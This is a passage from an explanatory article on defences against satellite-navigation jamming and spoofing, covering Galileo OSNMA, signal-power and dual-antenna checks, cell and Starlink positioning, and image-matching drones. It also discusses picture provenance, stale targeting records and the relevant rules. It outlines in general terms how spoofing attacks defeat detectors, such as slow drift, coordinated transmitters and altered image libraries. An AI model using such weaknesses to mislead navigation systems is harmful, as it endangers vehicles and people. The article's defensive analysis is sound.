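|---|---|---|
| Pirsiavash and colleagues | Rooftop, open sky, 24 hours | 99.87% |
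| Pirsiavash and colleagues | Van in downtown Calgary | Under 79% |
| Rusu-Casandra and Lohan | All drives, 23.9 hours | 95.18% |
| Rusu-Casandra and Lohan | Open country, some interference | 100% |
| Rusu-Casandra and Lohan | Trees and buildings, no interference | 86.89% |

The Calgary figures are the share of satellite checks that succeeded, while the Romanian figures are the share of time the receiver could compute a position from authenticated satellites alone, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable. In both places, though, the lowest figure came from a route where buildings or trees blocked the sky.

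Interference affected about 5% of the Romanian recordings. It was strongest beside heavy lorries and river vessels, and the researchers suspect it came from cheap jammers that people carry to avoid being tracked. During one strong burst, the receiver lost its authenticated position even though Galileo's other frequencies were clear, because the authentication tags are sent on only one frequency. A looser setting would have let the receiver use GPS satellites as well, but OSNMA doesn't yet authenticate GPS. Short gaps in authentication may not matter much, since Pirsiavash and colleagues note that a receiver can use authenticated navigation data for hours.

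Galileo is preparing a second service that would also check the distance measurements. It encrypts another of the satellites' signals and publishes the expected code sequences online in encrypted form. Receivers decrypt the sequences with keys that OSNMA releases later, then test whether the signal they recorded contained the right code. The European GNSS Service Centre reported that internal testing began in December 2025 (*Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*) and still described the service as a future addition in July 2026 (*Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*). The check won't happen in real time, which limits its value for steering a car. A rebroadcast signal would still contain the right code, so the receiver would need a good clock to notice the delay.

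### Power, direction and motion

A receiver can also look for physical signs of interference. One is the ratio of a satellite's signal to the background noise,

$$\frac{C}{N+I},$$

where $C$ is the strength of the signal, $N$ the ordinary noise and $I$ the interference. A jammer raises $I$, so the ratio falls as the total power rises. If the power rises and the ratio stays high, somebody is probably transmitting imitation satellite signals.

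Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, tested interference detection at the 2024 Jammertest with receivers that cost less than $400 each. The receivers detected interference more than 99% of the time. False alarms took up 0.1% to 0.8% of the periods without interference, mostly when a jammer was switching on or off.

Telling spoofing from jamming was much harder. With rebroadcast signals, the receivers correctly reported spoofing 53% to 67% of the time when they used satellites that stay fixed in the sky, and almost never when they used ordinary GPS satellites. In two of seven tests, one receiver never locked on to the false signals, so it had nothing to recognize. Another receiver mislabelled two kinds of plain jamming as spoofing about half the time.

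The low price still makes the method attractive for airports and harbours. Kriezis and colleagues compare it with a nine-station system at Madrid Airport, which cost millions of euros and can also find the direction of a transmitter. Fifty of the receivers would cost under $20,000 before installation and could detect weak jammers that stations on the perimeter miss. Phones may extend the coverage further. In *Field Detection of GNSS Interference Using Smartphones at Jammertest 2025* (2026), an app used the phone's power readings to detect both jamming and rebroadcast GNSS signals, on the ground and in an aircraft.

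Monitoring can occasionally identify the source of interference, which ship and aircraft broadcasts seldom do. Stations in Amsterdam and Trondheim helped researchers trace powerful interference over Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system, according to ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026). Monitoring stations can warn users about interference, but they don't tell a pilot where the aircraft is.

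Checking direction requires at least two antennas, which give nearly the same position if a single transmitter is spoofing both. In *Protection Levels Against Spoofing Using Dual Antennas*, Blanch, Lo and colleagues (2025) placed two antennas about 20 metres apart at the 2024 Jammertest, and their test caught every large position error. The test value stayed well below the alarm level when there was no interference. Many aircraft already carry several antennas, but their systems don't yet combine the readings this way. The method assumes a single transmitter, and coordinated transmitters like those of Tibaldo and colleagues could preserve much of the expected spacing between the two measured positions.

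Commercial receivers combine several such checks. u-blox's *Jamming and spoofing detection performance at Jammertest 2025 in Andøya, Norway* (2025) reports that the company's receiver followed the true route until the false signals grew strong, then stopped reporting a position. Competing receivers followed the false route, and in another test one was wrong by up to 1,000 metres. These results come from the manufacturer, which used unreleased software and didn't name the competing receivers. The company acknowledges that its receiver sometimes raised a spoofing alert when there was only jamming. This did no harm in the trial because the receiver kept navigating accurately, but a car that stopped at every alert would have stopped unnecessarily.

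Withholding a false position is also only a partial solution, because it leaves the vehicle without a position. A ship with radar and a lookout can manage for a while, but a small drone over water may not.

Comparing the satellite position with motion sensors catches sudden jumps but can miss a slow drift, because the sensors' own error also grows over time. TechSpot (2026) describes a spoofing trial at the 2024 Jammertest in which engineers from the Norwegian Metrology Service gradually strengthened a false signal for about 40 minutes, and the test site's reported location moved into the Norwegian Sea.

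The same problem affects clocks. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) evaluates a detector for mobile-phone networks, which need accurate time. The detector caught more than 95% of attacks that shifted the time by at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second, but missed most of those that shifted it by 0.1. Its false-alarm rate was 0.8 to 0.9%. If that rate applies to each five-minute observation window, one base station would raise more than two false alarms a day, and a network of 10,000 stations would raise over 20,000. An operator would have to look for simultaneous alarms at neighbouring stations or buy an independent source of time. TechSpot mentions one such source, White Rabbit, a fibre-optic system that distributes time to within a nanosecond, at extra cost.

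### Radio signals from elsewhere

A vehicle can also measure its distance from transmitters outside GNSS. The oldest method still in use is LORAN, a network of long-range ground transmitters dating from the Second World War. In *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, Kassas lists Britain, France, Saudi Arabia, Russia, South Korea and China among the countries building or modernizing such systems.

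Kassas, an engineer at Ohio State University, works on receivers that use mobile-phone masts and communications satellites instead. They need no help from the network operators. Kassas gives these accuracies for his laboratory's own trials:

| Signals | Vehicle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-phone masts | Drone | Better than 1 metre |
| Mobile-phone masts | Car | Nearly good enough to identify the lane |
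| Mobile-phone masts | Aircraft and high-altitude balloons | A few metres |
| Starlink satellites | Not specified | A few metres |

One car trial took place at Edwards Air Force Base during live GPS jamming, so the method has worked in the conditions it was meant for. However, the receivers' developers produced the figures, which do not cover how often a receiver failed to get a position. "Nearly lane level" accuracy would also not be enough for a self-driving car, which must determine its position within the lane.

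Masts are of little use in mid-ocean, but satellites can provide signals there. Kassas's team navigated a ship off Greenland using signals from communications satellites in low orbit. These signals are stronger than GPS signals and spread over more frequencies, so they are harder to jam across a wide area.

The alternatives to GNSS may still partly depend on it. Many mobile networks take their time from satellite receivers, so spoofing near a mast could mislead even a car that had stopped using GPS. If the mast's clock is wrong by 30 nanoseconds, the error that the slowest attack in the mobile-network study built up in five minutes, the measured distance is wrong by 9 metres unless the vehicle's receiver can estimate the clock error. LORAN and Starlink signals can also be jammed or imitated in principle, though an attacker would need different equipment for each.

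### Matching the ground to a stored image

Some drones navigate by comparing a camera's view of the ground with a stored satellite image. Software finds the patch of the image that fits best and reads off its coordinates. Between matches, motion sensors are used to update the position estimate. Radio jamming doesn't affect this method because the drone doesn't need to receive a signal.

Its accuracy depends on the camera, the match and the stored image. Suppose the software can match the two pictures to within two pixels, each covering half a metre of ground. That contributes an error of 1 metre. The drone must also know which way its camera points. At height $h$, an angular error of $\delta$ displaces the estimate by about

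$$h\tan\delta,$$

which is nearly 9 metres for one degree at 500 metres. Recognizing several landmarks in the same picture can reduce this error, because their arrangement reveals the camera's tilt.

Neither improvement helps if the stored image has the wrong coordinates. If they are off by 15 metres, a perfect match produces a position that is off by 15 metres. Instead of a satellite signal, the drone now depends on whoever photographed the area, aligned the image with the map and decided when to replace it. Someone who altered the image library could remotely mislead every drone that used it. A digital signature would reveal that alteration, but not a mistake made before the image was signed.

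The library can also become outdated when snow, floods or bomb damage change the features that the software looks for. A city under bombardment may change fastest where an army wants to fly. Open water and sand offer few features to match. Where there are rows of identical greenhouses, the software may find an excellent match in the wrong row. A developer can require a match to be much better than the second-best candidate, but the drone will then go longer without a position.

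### Signed pictures, watermarks and second satellites

The main safeguards for a picture that reaches a newsroom or an intelligence analyst are a record of its origin, a mark that identifies AI output, and another picture of the same place to compare it with. When fakes are rare, fake-image detectors raise too many false alarms to replace these safeguards.

C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, records how a picture was made and edited. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement of when and how it made the picture, along with a digital fingerprint of the file. If the pixels later change, the file no longer matches the fingerprint. Editing software that supports the standard can add another signed entry, so viewers can see that somebody cropped the picture or replaced part of it.

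If a satellite company digitally signed each image before selling it, an editor could check that a supposed image of a bombed base was the one the company released. But a screenshot loses the signature, and a missing signature isn't evidence of forgery while many genuine images have none. It is unclear how many satellite companies sign their images. The investigators who exposed the wartime fakes relied on dated archives, watermarks and newly taken images, which suggests that signatures were not yet common enough to help them.

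SynthID invisibly watermarks pictures from Google's image models. The watermark was useful against the picture of painted aircraft at an Iranian base because nobody had a legitimate reason to generate such a picture and present it as a real image. In other cases, the watermark may show only that someone used an AI tool to sharpen a real photograph.

Finding no mark in a picture is much less informative than finding one. Suppose 50 of 100 suspect pictures are fake, and the software finds a mark in 20 of the fakes. Of the other 80 pictures, 30 are fake, so the chance that an unmarked picture is fake has fallen only from 50% to 37.5%. It would fall less if forgers switched to models that don't add the mark.

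A new picture from another satellite company, such as Vantor's of Niamey airport, doesn't depend on what the forger did to the file. It is the strongest of the three checks against an invented explosion or bridge, but also the slowest. If a suitable satellite passes once a day and the sky is clear 40% of the time, the average wait for a clear picture is two and a half days. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but these are harder to interpret.

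The second company must also have taken its own image, because two websites that bought the same image from one supplier provide only one observation. A second ordinary photograph does not expose a decoy either.

### Keeping site records current

The cheapest protection against stale data is a date after which software refuses to treat a record as current. How long the record should last depends on how quickly places change. If a share $\lambda$ of sites changes use each year and a user can tolerate a share $p$ of outdated records, someone must recheck them after about

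$$t = \frac{p}{\lambda}$$

years. With the invented rate of one change per 1,000 sites each year, a limit of one outdated record in 1,000 requires an annual check. Checking 100,000 sites at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time.

An army could reduce the work by checking only the sites it is about to attack. Checking a list of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 10 hours each for 50 people. This is manageable only if the army has those people and commanders wait for them to finish. If a check is skipped, the expiry date will reveal it, unless a clerk renews the date without checking the site.

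Linked databases can spread mistakes as well as corrections, as when a vandalized place name passed from OpenStreetMap to Mapbox's customers. Each linked entry therefore needs a record of its own date and origin. Otherwise, software that copies one report into three databases may later count it as three reports.

Some targeting experts favour automatically comparing targets with public maps, which looks promising for a small list if a person examines any conflict. The Pentagon has announced an initiative on AI agents that is a step in this direction, according to The Decoder. No trial of such a check appears to be public, but the reviewers' workload is easy to estimate. Suppose seven of 1,000 targets have outdated military labels, and the comparison catches five of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 55 alerts, about 50 of them false. At half an hour each,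 the review would take less than 28 hours. The same false-alarm rate would produce too many alerts to review in an image archive, but it is acceptable here because the list is short and an error could kill a classroom of children.

The comparison fails if the public map copied its label from the same old survey, because the two labels would agree. If this were true of half the outdated entries, the comparison would catch two or three of the seven instead of five. The Minab school's website and social media accounts would have been better evidence than another map, because they came from people who used the building.

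An armed group could falsely label an ammunition store as a clinic on a map that anyone can edit. A conflict between the sources is therefore a reason for someone to investigate. Software that automatically deleted the target would be as easy to exploit as software that ignored the conflict.

### Binding rules and advice

Few rules require any of these safeguards. The clearest exception is in the EU, where every newly registered truck and bus has needed a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025. Tachographs record driving and rest times, which some drivers have a motive to falsify. Romania also requires authenticated Galileo positions in new patrol vessels, according to the European GNSS Service Centre.

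These requirements cover the device, while OSNMA's own terms limit how people may use the service. ESA promotes it for transport and other fields where safety matters, but the European Union's service document says that, without certified or legally approved additional systems, people may use it only where a failure could not injure anyone. The document also says that Galileo has no plans to certify receivers. Under these terms, a car maker could reasonably include OSNMA among several checks but could not base a safety case on it alone. The service is free, and ESA says that many receivers need only a software upgrade.

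The main international text on interference, a 2025 joint statement by the UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications (ICAO, IMO and ITU), is advisory. It urges states to protect satellite navigation from harmful interference. Kriezis and colleagues point out that none of the three agencies can force a state to stop interfering, especially when it cites national security. The ITU's constitution, which does bind its members, forbids harmful interference but leaves states free to run their military radio installations largely as they choose. Most large-scale interference seems to be military, so this exception covers much of it.

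American recall law is binding on makers of self-driving vehicles, but it works mainly after something has gone wrong. Waymo had to report the Phoenix collision as a safety defect and correct both its software and its map. The law sets no standard for how recent a map must be or how a car should check its position, and a maker can't issue a recall over a road edge it doesn't know is missing from its map.

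The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The United States hasn't ratified it, but the UN mission that investigated Minab judged the strike by the same standard. American doctrine also obliges commanders to distinguish military from civilian sites, but it makes vetting the underlying intelligence optional, according to The Decoder. A commander with 1,000 targets and a few days has a lot of room to argue about what was feasible. A rule requiring someone to have confirmed each building's use within the past year would leave less room, and an auditor could check the dates in an afternoon.
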